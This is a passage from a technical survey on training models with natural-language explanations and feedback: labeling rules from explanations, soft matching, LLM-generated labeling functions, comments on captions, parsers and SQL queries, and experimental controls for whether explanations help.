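A rule made from an explanation applies only to sentences worded much like the explanation, so its coverage, the share of examples it labels, is usually low. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured nine hand-written labeling functions for one version of the Spouse data. Each function labeled 4.2% of the sentences on average, and all nine together labeled 25.8%. A classifier can learn other wordings from the labeled sentences, but those sentences all resemble the explanations to some degree. Each new subject area also needs more work on the grammar.

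Suppose an annotator marks a couple as married "because the words 'his wife' are between the two names, and the names are at most three words apart". Here are four invented sentences:

1. Tom Hale and his wife Ana Ruiz bought a farm.
2. Tom Hale and his spouse Ana Ruiz bought a farm.
3. Tom Hale lives with his wife Ana Ruiz.
4. Tom Hale and his sister Ana Ruiz bought a farm.

The first three couples are married, but an exact match finds only the first. It misses the second because the sentence uses a synonym, and the third because four words separate the names. It makes no false matches here.

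### Graded matching

*Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) replaced these yes/no tests with scores between 0 and 1. Its program first translates an explanation into a logical form, using a parser trained to assign higher probability to readings that are true of the annotator's example. It keeps only the most probable reading, and human checkers judged 84% to 95% of these readings correct, depending on the data set. The program then splits the logical form into clauses and scores each with four modules.

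The *string matching module* compares a phrase from the explanation with every position in the sentence. For the word at position i, it takes several short windows of text, such as the word alone or the word with its neighbour, and a neural network turns each window into a vector cᵢⱼ. The phrase becomes a vector q, and the score is a weighted sum of similarities:

sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · cos(D cᵢⱼ, D q)

The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The matrix D and the window weights vⱼ are learned. The module first learns to find random phrases in the sentences they were taken from. This doesn't teach it that "good" and "great" mean nearly the same, so Wang and colleagues added a second objective that makes phrases from explanations of the same label more similar and phrases from explanations of different labels less similar.

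The *soft counting module* handles distances. It gives 1 if the limit holds and a fixed lower score, μ, if the sentence misses it by a small margin. The *deterministic function module* handles positions such as "left of" and "between", which are either true or false, so it gives only 0 or 1. The *logical calculation module* combines the results. Within a clause, it multiplies each word's similarity score by the 0 or 1 for its position and takes the highest product. It then joins the clauses:

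- p and q = max(p + q − 1, 0)
- p or q = min(p + q, 1)
- not p = 1 − p

When all scores are 0 or 1, these formulas give ordinary logic. For scores in between, "and" starts at 1 and subtracts the amount by which each clause falls short of 1, so clauses at 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3, and four clauses at 0.75 give 0. A long explanation therefore scores well only if every clause nearly matches. With "or", two half-matches count as a full match.

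The table applies this to the four sentences, with invented similarity scores and μ = 0.5.

| Sentence | "his wife" between the names | At most three words apart | Whole rule | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. his wife | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2. his spouse | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| 3. lives with his wife | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4. his sister | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | no |

The rule now covers all three couples, but it ranks the brother and sister above one of those couples. The second training objective can correct this if another annotator has used "his sister" to explain a sibling label. If nobody has, the module may well treat the two phrases as similar.

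Sentences that match a rule exactly become ordinary training data. Each remaining sentence gets the label of its best-matching rule, and its score u determines how much it counts in training. In a batch of such sentences, the weight of sentence j is

ωⱼ = exp(θuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(θuₖ),

where θ controls how strongly training favours the better matches. Data programming, by contrast, combines the votes of all the rules that apply. The classifier and the string matching module then train together.

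### Results on relations and reviews

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two relation-extraction datasets, TACRED (relations such as a person's employer) and SemEval (relations such as cause and effect), and on classifying the sentiment of restaurant and laptop reviews. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the explanations. Scores are F1 out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

| | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
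|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 170 | 203 | 45 | 40 |
| Exact rules, precision | 83.2 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| Exact rules, recall | 13.6 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Exact rules, F1 | 23.3 | 33.9 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Exact rules with data programming | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Classifier trained on exact matches | 41.4 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| Same classifier, labels collected in the same time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
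| Neural Execution Tree | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

When the exact rules matched an example, they were right more than 80% of the time, but they missed most examples. Adding explanations barely helped, as recall on TACRED rose only from 11.8% with 100 explanations to 13.6% with 170.

Training a classifier on the exact matches raised F1 on TACRED by 18 points, and soft matching added another 4. Most of the extra coverage therefore came from the classifier, as it did in BabbleLabble. When Wang and colleagues switched off soft string matching, F1 fell by 4 to 9 points across the four sets, but switching off soft counting lowered it by at most one point, so synonyms were a much bigger obstacle than distances.

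The sentiment results are weaker evidence. Data programming scored 71.2 on restaurants whether it had 45, 60 or 75 explanations, with no variation between runs, which suggests that its classifier gave nearly every review the same label. If so, the method beat a classifier that ignores the text by less than five points on restaurants and about one on laptops.

On TACRED, the 170 explanations were about as useful as 2,500 labels, or 15 labels each. An explanation took about twice as long to write as a label, so using explanations took roughly one-seventh of the time. As with BabbleLabble, this comparison leaves out the work of building the parser's vocabulary.

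The researchers also replaced the restaurant classifier with one built on BERT, a pretrained language model. Its score with exact matches alone rose to 79.9, and soft matching added only 1.5 points, down from 4.7. BERT already represents similar words in similar ways, so it probably provided some of the benefit of soft matching on its own.

### Explaining answers to questions

Classification has a fixed set of labels, but in reading comprehension the answer can be any stretch of a paragraph. In *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2020) adapted soft rules to this task by asking annotators to write explanations with variables.

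One example asks when Queen Victoria's funeral was held, and the paragraph says it was held on Saturday, 2 February. The annotator sets X to "funeral" and Y to "held" and states, among other things, that X is within three words to the left of Y, "on" comes directly before the answer, and the answer should be a date. To apply these rules to "When was Brazelton killed?", the program first looks for phrases that play the same roles, and finds "Brazelton" for X and "killed" for Y. It then looks for phrases with the same meaning in the paragraph, tries possible answers and keeps the combination that best fits the rules.

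The paragraph says that Brazelton "was eventually tracked down and killed on Monday August 19, 1878". There are five words between X and Y, but the explanation allows three. Ye and colleagues score a distance d against a limit L as

max(1 − ¼ · ((d − L) / (L + 1))², 0)

whenever d exceeds L. Here this is 1 − ¼ · (2/4)² = 0.9375, and the other conditions hold, so the program accepts the date with 93.75% confidence. Under this formula, "within three words" still earns some credit at ten words and none at eleven, whereas "directly before" earns 0.75 at a distance of one word and nothing at two.

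With 26 explanations, the rules answered 424 unlabeled questions exactly and 1,048 more by soft matching. The full system scored an F1 of 70.1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Ordinary answers collected in the same amount of time, 65 minutes, gave an F1 of 16.4. Matching the explanations took about 1,100 ordinary answers, so the paper claims a twelvefold speedup.

Soft matching alone contributed little to this result. A BERT model trained on the exact matches scored 38.4, and adding the soft matches raised this to 42.0. The score rose to 70.1 when the researchers also trained the model on its own answers to the remaining questions and let it adjust the matching modules. With only 13 explanations, the procedure was unstable, averaging 44.0 with a standard deviation of almost 18.

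The twelvefold speedup also excludes the time spent writing explanations that failed. Workers wrote 2,065 explanations for SQuAD, and the researchers accepted 570. The parser could process 163 of those, and 130 of the 163 gave the right answer on the example they were written for. The 65 minutes cover only 26 usable explanations. If an annotator has to write 4.4 acceptable explanations for each usable one, the speedup shrinks to less than threefold, and if the rejected ones count too, it disappears.

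Ye and colleagues then tested the matched questions as training data. A model trained on the exact matches from 52 explanations scored 58.1. With human answers to the same questions it scored 64.3, so wrong answers lowered the score by about six points. With an equal number of randomly chosen questions it scored 71.4, so the similarity of the matched questions lowered it by another seven. Labeling more sentences with a rule therefore doesn't necessarily add much variety to the training data.

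### Replacing the grammar

Soft matching helps only once an explanation has been parsed, and Ye and colleagues' parser could handle fewer than a third of the accepted ones. *Teach me how to Label* replaced the hand-built grammar with T5, a text-to-text model from Google, fine-tuned to translate descriptions directly into Python. Its author collected labeling functions from public code, wrote descriptions for them, and used half of the resulting 193 pairs for training and half for testing.

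The best model had a BLEU score of 39 out of 100, a measure of how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference. Only 5% of its functions matched the reference exactly, or about five of the 97 in each test. Exact matching can miss correct functions, because there are many ways to write the same function. But the generated functions were not run on any data, and no classifier was trained on their labels, so it is unclear how useful they were.

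### Rules written by large language models

Larger language models can write working functions from a description of the task and the labels, without this kind of training. Annotators' explanations are therefore no longer necessary.

These functions label far more text than functions written by people, but high coverage can be misleading. In 2023 experiments, Huang and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, generate eight functions for the Spouse data, which together labeled every sentence. One of their published examples, for spam comments on YouTube, shows how a function can reach full coverage. It searches for five words, including "like" and "watch", and labels any comment without them as not spam, although the prompt allowed it to abstain.

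On Spouse, the generated functions were right 81% of the time on average, but always answering "not married" would be right more often because so few of the pairs are married. When Huang and colleagues used the Snorkel software to combine the functions' votes, the human-written functions had an F1 score of 0.498 and the generated ones 0.395. Averaged over five ways of combining votes, the generated functions scored slightly higher, 0.325 to 0.282.

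In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written by language models are often shallow because they rely on individual words. Their system, EXPONA, adds small classifiers that abstain when unsure, and functions that use a pretrained model's representation of a text's meaning. It uses a few labeled examples to set the thresholds and discard unreliable functions. Across eleven data sets it labeled 98.9% of examples on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier generators, including the systems from *The ALCHEmist* (2024) and *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* Classifiers trained on its labels scored 3% to 46% higher in relative terms. Like Wang and colleagues' method, EXPONA supplements exact word rules with graded ones.

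A language model can also label the data directly instead of writing rules. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was the most accurate on six of seven data sets, all except a set of chemistry texts with specialised vocabulary. However, the paper calls the cost prohibitive. Its repaired rules ran 56 to 1,312 times faster than labeling with a much smaller model, and outperformed that model on most data sets. Rules did better in *The ALCHEmist*, where generated programs outperformed direct labeling on five of eight data sets at about 1/500 of the cost. The comparison probably depends heavily on which model does the direct labeling, and the models have improved since both papers.

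The most recent comparison suggests that coverage is still the main weakness of rules. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write search patterns and used them as the final classifier. On 200 questions from bank customers, the patterns applied to only 62.5% of the questions but were right on 97.6% of those. The same model, prompted directly, was right on 98% of all the questions.

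When researchers asked a language model for patterns that find personal details in court decisions, the results depended most on the type of detail. The first patterns had an F1 score of 74.2 for dates, quantities and case numbers, which have a regular form, but only 7.4 for names, places and other details defined by meaning. The program then showed the model its errors over several rounds and kept only changes that still worked on separate data. This raised the score to 83.5 for the first group and 44.4 for the second. Direct prompting scored 57.4 on the second group, but it took about 1.5 seconds per passage, while the patterns took less than a millisecond.

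### Do people's explanations still help?

Huang and colleagues tested this by adding human rules of thumb to the prompt, for example that spam comments ask users to subscribe to a channel. Compared with a task description alone, the rules improved the labels on two of six data sets and worsened them on the other four. Codex had evidently learned much of this information already or made poor use of it. Newer models may behave differently.

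In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep people involved throughout. Users and a language model both write labeling functions by filling in a structured form, and the system picks out doubtful examples for people to check. In their study, this method was at least as accurate as the alternatives and much faster. But the language model that labeled on its own was GPT-3.5 Turbo, already several years old, so the study provides little evidence on whether current models need this much supervision.

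Kovács and colleagues found a clearer benefit when people commented on rules that already existed. They read the learned patterns, found three faults and wrote one sentence about each. One pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, so they told the model never to match numbers of that form. After one round of repairs, which took 92 seconds, the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The other two corrections added 3.4 and 0.6 points, and a category that nobody had commented on fell by 2.7. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so only the gain on quantities is clearly due to the feedback.

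## Written corrections of a model's own outputs

The comments that Kovács and colleagues wrote on faulty search patterns led quickly to repairs because a pattern is a short text that a language model can rewrite. A neural network is harder to correct because a comment on its output doesn't show which of its millions of parameters to change. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups asked people to comment on image captions, misunderstood questions and database queries, and looked for ways to use those comments to improve the output.

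### Rewards for single phrases

Ling and Fidler worked with MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Their network writes a caption as a series of phrases, such as "(a cat) (sitting) (on a sidewalk) (next to a street)", so a teacher can comment on one phrase at a time.

Mechanical Turk workers gave the feedback in two stages. First, workers rated 9,000 of the network's captions and found errors in 5,150. Other workers then corrected 4,174 of these. They chose whether something was wrong, missing or unnecessary, wrote a comment, picked a type of mistake (such as object or action), highlighted the faulty words and typed a replacement. If errors remained, they could add another comment. On average they did 2.2 rounds per caption, although the researchers paid for only one. The comments averaged eight words. When something had to be replaced, 89% of the comments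 named the wrong word and 89% named the right one.

Each comment is about one caption, but the captioning network writes new captions throughout its training. Ling and Fidler therefore trained a second network, the feedback network, to read a new caption next to the old comment and classify each phrase as correct, wrong or not relevant. Given the comment "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat", it should mark "a cat" as wrong and "a dog" as correct. The comment is the feedback network's only source of information about what the photograph shows. Weston's forward prediction instead used replies as text for the learner to predict.

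The workers' highlighting supplied the training examples. The highlighted phrase was labeled "wrong", its replacement "correct" and every other phrase "not relevant". On new comments, the feedback network classified 74.7% of phrases correctly. That may be a weak result, because if one phrase in four is highlighted, as in the cat caption, a program that always answers "not relevant" is right 75% of the time. The paper compares the network only with other versions of itself.

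The classification then becomes part of a reward for each phrase:

reward(phrase) = r(caption) + λ · f(phrase)

Here r is based on BLEU scores that compare the whole caption with a reference caption, f is 1 for a correct phrase, −1 for a wrong one and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight of the comment. During training, the network samples a caption and compares its rewards with those of the caption it currently rates highest. A phrase becomes more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative.

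Suppose the highest-rated caption is "a cat on a sidewalk", with r = 0.5, the sampled one is "a dog on a sidewalk", with r = 0.6, and λ is 1. The difference is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for "on a sidewalk" and (0.6 + 1) − (0.5 − 1) = 2.1 for the animal. Without the comment, it would be 0.1 for both, and the network would learn as much about the sidewalk as about the dog. The comment thus reduces the credit assignment problem.

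### Comments compared with more captions

Ling and Fidler claimed that their network learned more from comments than from additional human captions. They started every version from the same trained network, trained it further on the 9,000 images, and tested it on 4,000 others. The score is a weighted sum of the BLEU scores for sequences of one to four words.

| Text available for each image | Score |
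|---|---|
| Starting network, no further training | 104.12 |
| Five human captions | 106.55 |
| Four human captions and the comments | 107.67 |
| One human caption | 104.93 |
| One corrected caption | 105.50 |
| One corrected caption and the comments | 106.03 |

Replacing one of the five human captions with the comments raised the score by 1.1 points. In the tests with one caption, about half of the gain came from the corrected caption, which the network used as an ordinary reference, and the other half came from the comments. Images without a usable correction kept a human caption. The corrected caption has the same role as the refinements that language models write in later methods.

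The comparison favours the comments in a way that the paper doesn't discuss. The network had already trained on 7,000 of the 9,000 images and their human captions, so for those images only the comments gave it new information.

For *Teaching Machines to Describe Images with Natural Language Feedback* (2017), the workers not only wrote comments but also highlighted the phrase at fault, gave a replacement and marked the type of mistake. In the public NIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that the feedback network learned from all of these, and asked how well it would do with the sentence alone. The published paper answers this only partly, because every version of the network used the highlighting and the replacements as training labels. Leaving out the type of mistake lowered accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.3%.

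Two reviewers doubted that the gains were statistically significant. One added that the baseline's BLEU-4 score, about 20, was far below the 30 or so of the best captioning systems at the time. The printed totals also contain small errors, and recomputing them from the four BLEU scores lowers the gain from 1.1 points to about 0.8. In the published paper's human evaluation, people preferred the captions of the network trained with comments 52.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance would take about 1,800 comparisons.

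Ling and Fidler measured annotator effort in keystrokes, counting each letter and each quality rating as one, and reported a saving of almost half. They attributed most of the saving to the rating stage, where a caption that was already good enough needed only one click. Much of the saving therefore came from not rewriting good captions, which doesn't require any comments.

The saving also depends on how many rounds one counts. One comment and its replacement come to about 9.5 words, so a single round for 4,174 captions takes about 40,000 words. Writing a new ten-word caption for all 9,000 images would take 90,000. But the workers averaged 2.2 rounds, which brings the total to about 88,000 words and leaves almost no saving. Counting keystrokes also leaves out the time people spend looking for the mistake, choosing its type and highlighting it. Hancock and colleagues used a better measure,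 annotation time, which Ling and Fidler did not report. Ling and Fidler's results support the narrower claim that comments on a model's mistakes contain information that its existing captions lack. It remains unknown whether collecting these comments improves the model with less human effort than writing new captions.

### Learning to read the user's own wording

People who ask a question usually can't check the answer the way they could check a caption against a photograph, but they do know what they meant. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2018) describes a training method based on this. In one example, a user asks how many places Brad was employed at before September 10th. The system translates the question into a logical form and restates it as "find employment Brad had, prior to September 10th". The user agrees but adds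 that the system should also count the places.

The user's reply contains neither a logical form nor the answer, so the system needs a way to interpret it. Labutov and colleagues trained two semantic parsers together. The question parser reads only the question u and gives each logical form y a probability. The feedback parser also reads the user's reply f. The system scores a logical form by the product of the two probabilities,

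P(y | u) × P(y | u, f),

and rules out the form that the user has just corrected. It treats the best remaining form as the right answer and trains both parsers on it. There are too many possible forms to list, so the program samples them from the parsers and keeps the best one it finds.

The table applies this to the question about Brad, with invented probabilities.

| Reading | Question parser | Feedback parser | Product |
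|---|---|---|---|
| list his jobs before September 10th | 0.5 | 0.3 | ruled out |
| count his jobs after September 10th | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| count his jobs before September 10th | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

If the system learned only that its first reading was wrong, it would move to the next most probable one and count the jobs after September 10th. The reply prevents this because the user accepted the date and asked only for a count. Training then raises the probability that the question parser assigns to the third reading. The parser has to interpret new questions without feedback.

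The two parsers could also agree because the feedback parser had learned to ignore replies and copy the question parser. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on 300 questions with correct logical forms, so the method still needs some expert annotation.

The researchers gathered 4,321 replies to misread questions about email and biographical research. The misreadings came from an older, grammar-based parser, so the replies didn't depend on the parsers being trained. This suggests that a company could train a new system on the conversation logs of an old one. But the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote the replies hadn't asked the questions. They saw someone else's question, the system's restatement and a table of people and dates from the supposed conversation, and imagined the rest of the conversation.

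Labutov and colleagues trained a question parser on 300 to 1,700 questions with replies and tested it on 1,285 new questions. A parser that learned from its own guesses got worse once those guesses greatly outnumbered the 300 correct examples. Training two copies together prevented the decline, and ruling out the reading the user had corrected helped a little more. The full method performed best. Its lead grew as the researchers added training questions, and it was larger on difficult questions, where users had to correct several things at once.

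But even the versions that ignored the replies found the right logical form for more than 80% of the questions they trained on, so the replies could raise that figure by less than 20 points. The paper also compares training with replies only to training without them, so it doesn't show how many correct logical forms would have helped as much as the replies did.

The replies contained few mistakes. Workers corrected a reading that was already right in about 4% of replies and accepted a wrong one in about 1%. They overlooked errors more often when the correct logical form was long. This is worse than random noise because the feedback is least reliable on the questions where the parser most needs it.

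### Correcting a database query

Database queries show precisely what a comment has to refer to, because the wrong output and the right one are both formal expressions. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, collected written corrections of queries in SQL, the standard language for requesting data from databases. One question asks for all the locations whose names contain the word "film". The parser produced

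`SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

This query searches the table `Locations` for names that contain "film" and returns the addresses. The comment was "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations." The correct query is

`SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

The change is a single word, but a program has to make several connections to find it. It must link "Address" to the column of that name after `SELECT`, and "the name of the locations" to `Location_Name`, one of four columns in the table, despite the different wording. The wrong query already contains `Location_Name` after `WHERE`, so the program has to work out that the user wants it after `SELECT`. It must also replace the address with the name instead of returning both. The word "wrong" suggests this, and the original question confirms it because it includes no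 request for addresses.

The comment doesn't mention films. Read on its own, it is a request for the names of all the locations in the table. The program keeps the condition only if it treats the comment as a change to the existing query.

Elgohary and colleagues tested a simple method based on matching words. For each of the other queries that the parser had ranked as likely, it lists the tables and columns that appear in either that query or the wrong one, but not both. It then picks the query with the most listed items named in the comment. For the correct film query, the list contains only `Address`, because `Location_Name` is in both the correct query and the wrong one. For a query that returned `Location_ID`, the list would contain `Address` and `Location_ID`, but the comment names only `Address`. Both queries therefore score 1, and the method can't choose between them.

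### Human and model accuracy on written corrections

The film query comes from SPLASH, a collection of 9,314 corrections. To create it, the researchers ran a parser on questions from Spider, a set of questions about 200 databases, and kept the queries it got wrong. Ten annotators saw each query as a list of steps in plain English, such as "find the name, salary of instructor table", so they didn't need to know SQL. They described the mistake in at most 15 words, taking six minutes per query on average. Other annotators then paraphrased the comments to vary the wording.

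More than 78% of the wrong queries needed at most three edits, and most edits changed a single item, usually the name of a table or column. The most common complaint in the comments, at 36%, was that the query returned the wrong information, as in the film example. Another 19% concerned a wrong condition.

The best of the first models was EditSQL, an existing parser for conversations that builds each query by editing the previous one. A year later, in *NL-EDIT*, Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021) trained a model to translate the comment into a list of edits instead of writing a new query. For the film example, the edits would be to remove `Address` from `SELECT` and add `Location_Name`. A program then applies the edits and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. The researchers also gave the model links between words in the comment and matching words in the question, the column names and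 the steps that the annotator had read.

The table shows how many of the 962 wrong test queries each method corrected completely.

| Method | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Parser's second choice, ignoring the comment | 11.9% |
| Parser trained further on comments, without seeing the wrong query | 13.7% |
| Matching words in the comment | 16.6% |
| EditSQL with comment and wrong query | 25.2% |
| NL-EDIT trained without comments | 19.8% |
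| NL-EDIT | 41.2% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 81.5% |

The human figure comes from a reading of 200 comments, not from people correcting queries. The researchers judged that 81.5% of the comments fully described the correction, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% merely rephrased the question. A person who also had the question might repair some queries despite incomplete comments, but might also misread some complete ones.

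EditSQL did use the comments, since its accuracy fell to 5.6% when the researchers shuffled them among the test queries. But a comment about the wrong query can be worse than no comment. NL-EDIT corrected 19.8% of the queries when trained without comments, nearly half as many as with them, because the parser made some mistakes regularly enough for the model to learn to correct them. The comments therefore added about 21 percentage points.

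Removing the plain-English steps lowered NL-EDIT's accuracy to 26.8%, while removing the original question lowered it only to 38.3%. The steps were the model's only description of the wrong query, and the annotators had read them before commenting. The annotators never wrote "group by" because the steps expressed that operation as "for each". The wording of a comment depends on what the system showed its author, so a model given different text may not recognise what the comment refers to.

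NL-EDIT also made 17% of the queries worse. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a query needed more than two edits. Some queries needed only one edit, and it still failed to correct them. In 15% of these, the comment was wrong or didn't describe an edit, and in 29% the model made the right edit along with unnecessary ones. Most of the rest failed because the model didn't connect the comment to the right column. In response to a comment about left-handed players, for example, the model added a condition on `birth_date` instead of `hand`.

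Written corrections also became less useful as parsers improved. With one comment per wrong query, NL-EDIT raised the accuracy of the parser behind SPLASH on Spider from 41.3% to 61.6%. For RAT-SQL, a stronger parser, it raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 74.0%. A better parser leaves fewer queries to correct, but NL-EDIT also corrected only 21.3% of RAT-SQL's mistakes. RAT-SQL's wrong queries didn't need more edits than the other parser's, but the researchers suspected that the mistakes were harder to locate because the queries were longer and more complex.

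### Replacing the person who comments

The original annotations for SPLASH took six minutes per comment, or more than 400 hours in total. The NL-EDIT researchers therefore generated 50,000 additional examples automatically by introducing errors into correct queries and filling in templates such as "you should find {column} instead". These examples raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.2%.

Templates don't sound like real users, so Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, fine-tuned T5 to rewrite them in the style of the human comments. A program fills in each template by comparing the wrong query with the correct one. It was hard to keep the rewritten comments true to that correction, so the researchers also trained a model to score how well a comment matched its template. They compared against templates because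 some of the human comments in SPLASH were inaccurate or incomplete. With only 20%, 10% or 5% of the human comments, adding simulated ones brought the correction model to about the accuracy it reached with the full human set. The simulated comments can teach a model how to read corrections, but they contain no information that wasn't already in the correct query, so a user whose question has no known answer still has to write the comment.

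Text-to-SQL systems have since improved greatly. *SQLens* (2025) reports that recent ones score around 80% on Spider, though this may not be directly comparable with earlier figures. Correction has also become largely automatic. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that run a query, pass the result or error message to a language model and have it revise the query, and *ACTS-SQL* (2026) calls this a common approach. This works well for a misspelled column name, which produces an error. But the wrong film query runs without an error and returns a plausible list of addresses, so the model has to compare the result with the question to notice the mistake.

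## Tests of whether the explanation's content matters

When Elgohary and colleagues shuffled their written corrections among the test queries, the accuracy of the parser EditSQL fell sharply, so the parser must have been using the content of the corrections. A higher score with explanations than without them is weaker evidence that a model uses their content, because several other things can raise a score.

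### Other causes of a higher score

Suppose a phishing filter trained on 1,000 labeled emails has an F1 score of 0.60, and one trained on the same emails with an explanation for each scores 0.65. At the rate Hancock and colleagues measured, the 1,000 explained emails would have taken as long to prepare as 2,000 labeled ones, so extra labels might have raised the score as much. The explanations may also have helped only because they named useful words. In Srivastava and colleagues' email study, hand-picked keywords accounted for almost half of the gain that statements brought over single words.

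If the network learns to write the explanations as well as the labels, the extra task may act as a regularizer, something that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Writing some other text might then help just as much. If the network reads the explanations, they give the classifier more input features, whatever the words mean. An explanation of a test example may also reveal its label.

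Each of these possibilities has its own control:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Annotators spent more time | Give the other classifier the labels that people could have collected in that time |
| Explanations name useful words | Use only the keywords, or shuffle the words |
| Any writing task helps | Have the network write other text, or explanations of other examples |
| Extra inputs help | Replace the words with random ones |
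| Explanations reveal the label | Provide explanations during training only |

The baseline without explanations is still necessary because an explanation from another example can mislead a network. A large gap between correct and shuffled explanations may therefore partly reflect harm from the shuffled ones.

### Half a million explanations and no gain

The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) data set contains 570,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. A program has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid Mechanical Turk workers to explain the labels. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis says the adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The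 researchers graded 1,000 of the explanations and estimated an error rate of just under 10%.

Their network turns the two sentences into vectors and predicts the label from them. An added component writes an explanation from the same vectors, and training reduces

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

with α = 0.6. A poor explanation therefore also changes the vectors from which the network predicts the label. If the explanations taught it something about inference, its labels should improve. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without them, and the runs varied by about 0.25 points. More than half a million explanations made no measurable difference.

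The network could have learned to write explanations without connecting them to its labels. Camburu and colleagues therefore trained another version that writes an explanation first and then predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but the researchers judged 64% of the explanations correct, compared with 35% for the first network. They checked the first network's explanations only on examples that it had labeled correctly.

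In the same experiment, a network that read the workers' explanations without the sentences predicted the right label 96.83% of the time. Workers tended to use different wording for each label, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs. A program given such explanations at test time could appear to improve from 84% to nearly 97% by inferring the workers' labels from their wording.

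Camburu and colleagues also tested whether writing any text would help as much as writing explanations. They compared a network trained on labels alone, one that also wrote explanations, and one that also copied out the premise and hypothesis, reusing each network's sentence vectors on ten other tasks, such as judging film reviews and recognising paraphrases. Compared with the labels-only network, the copying network was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, while the explaining network was better on four and worse on one. The content of the text therefore seems to have mattered. But the gains were small (from 88.46% to 88.78% on one task, for example), and ten comparisons at the 5% level can easily produce a false positive. Copying is also a different task from explaining, so training the network to write explanations that belong to other pairs would have been a closer control.

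*e-ViL* (2021) extended these explanations to image-sentence pairs and built a benchmark for models that answer and explain together. Because a model can answer well and explain badly, the benchmark scores the two separately and multiplies the results. A simple merge left 36% of the explanations low in quality, so the researchers had to filter them. They also noted that people could guess many explanations in an older data set without seeing the image. For example, the explanation for the answer "surfing" was that the woman is riding a wave on a surfboard, which adds almost nothing to the label.

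### Descriptions seen only in training

Explanations have little to add in SNLI, where labels are plentiful. They should matter more in few-shot learning, where a program learns a new concept from a handful of examples. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) includes one such task. A network saw four images that shared a pattern, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth image fit. It had trained on 9,000 similar problems that came with descriptions of the pattern, but the new problems had no descriptions.

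The researchers trained two components on the practice problems. The interpreter estimates the probability that image x matches description w:

f(x; w) = σ(enc(w) · rep(x))

Here enc(w) and rep(x) are vectors for the description and the image, and σ converts their product into a number between 0 and 1. The other component writes descriptions from example images. For a new pattern, it writes ten candidate descriptions, and the program keeps the one that the interpreter rates as the best match for the four images. The interpreter then applies that description to the fifth image, so every judgement depends on a description.

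To test whether this intermediate step was necessary, Andreas and colleagues trained another network to predict the descriptions only as a side task. They also tested both methods on string editing, where the program sees five words that a hidden rule has changed and must apply the rule to a sixth. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column for new patterns uses the validation problems, and the other two use the test problems.

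| Method | Images | Images, new patterns | String editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| Descriptions as a side task | 64 | 69 | 59 |
| Descriptions as hypotheses | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| Correct description supplied | 78 | 80 | – |

The side task did not improve results on the test images and lowered the string-editing score by three points, although it helped with new image patterns. Treating descriptions as hypotheses helped everywhere, but on string editing the gain depended on searching through many of them. With a single generated description, the program scored 66% on the validation problems, the same as without language. With 100 candidates it scored 80%, more than the 75% it reached with human-written descriptions, some of which were remarks such as "I have no idea". As in Goldwasser and Roth's solitaire experiments, a few labeled examples were enough to rule out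 bad readings.

English was not essential to this result. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, the program scored 76% with 100 candidates. The benefit seems to come from using a compact language whose expressions correspond to plausible rules, and both ordinary English and some formal notations fit that description.

A third experiment used reinforcement learning. An agent had to find treasure buried at a fixed position relative to a landmark, without knowing which landmark or position. It sampled 100 instructions similar to those it had seen in training, tried each one, and continued with the one that earned the most reward. It soon earned more than an agent trained on the same tasks without instructions, because even randomly sampled instructions are sensible things to try, unlike random movements.

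Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, doubted that the program had to produce a description at all. Their network turns each image into a vector, averages the vectors of a category's examples into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the category with the most similar prototype. During training, another component also has to write the category's description from its prototype:

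total loss = classification loss + λ × description loss

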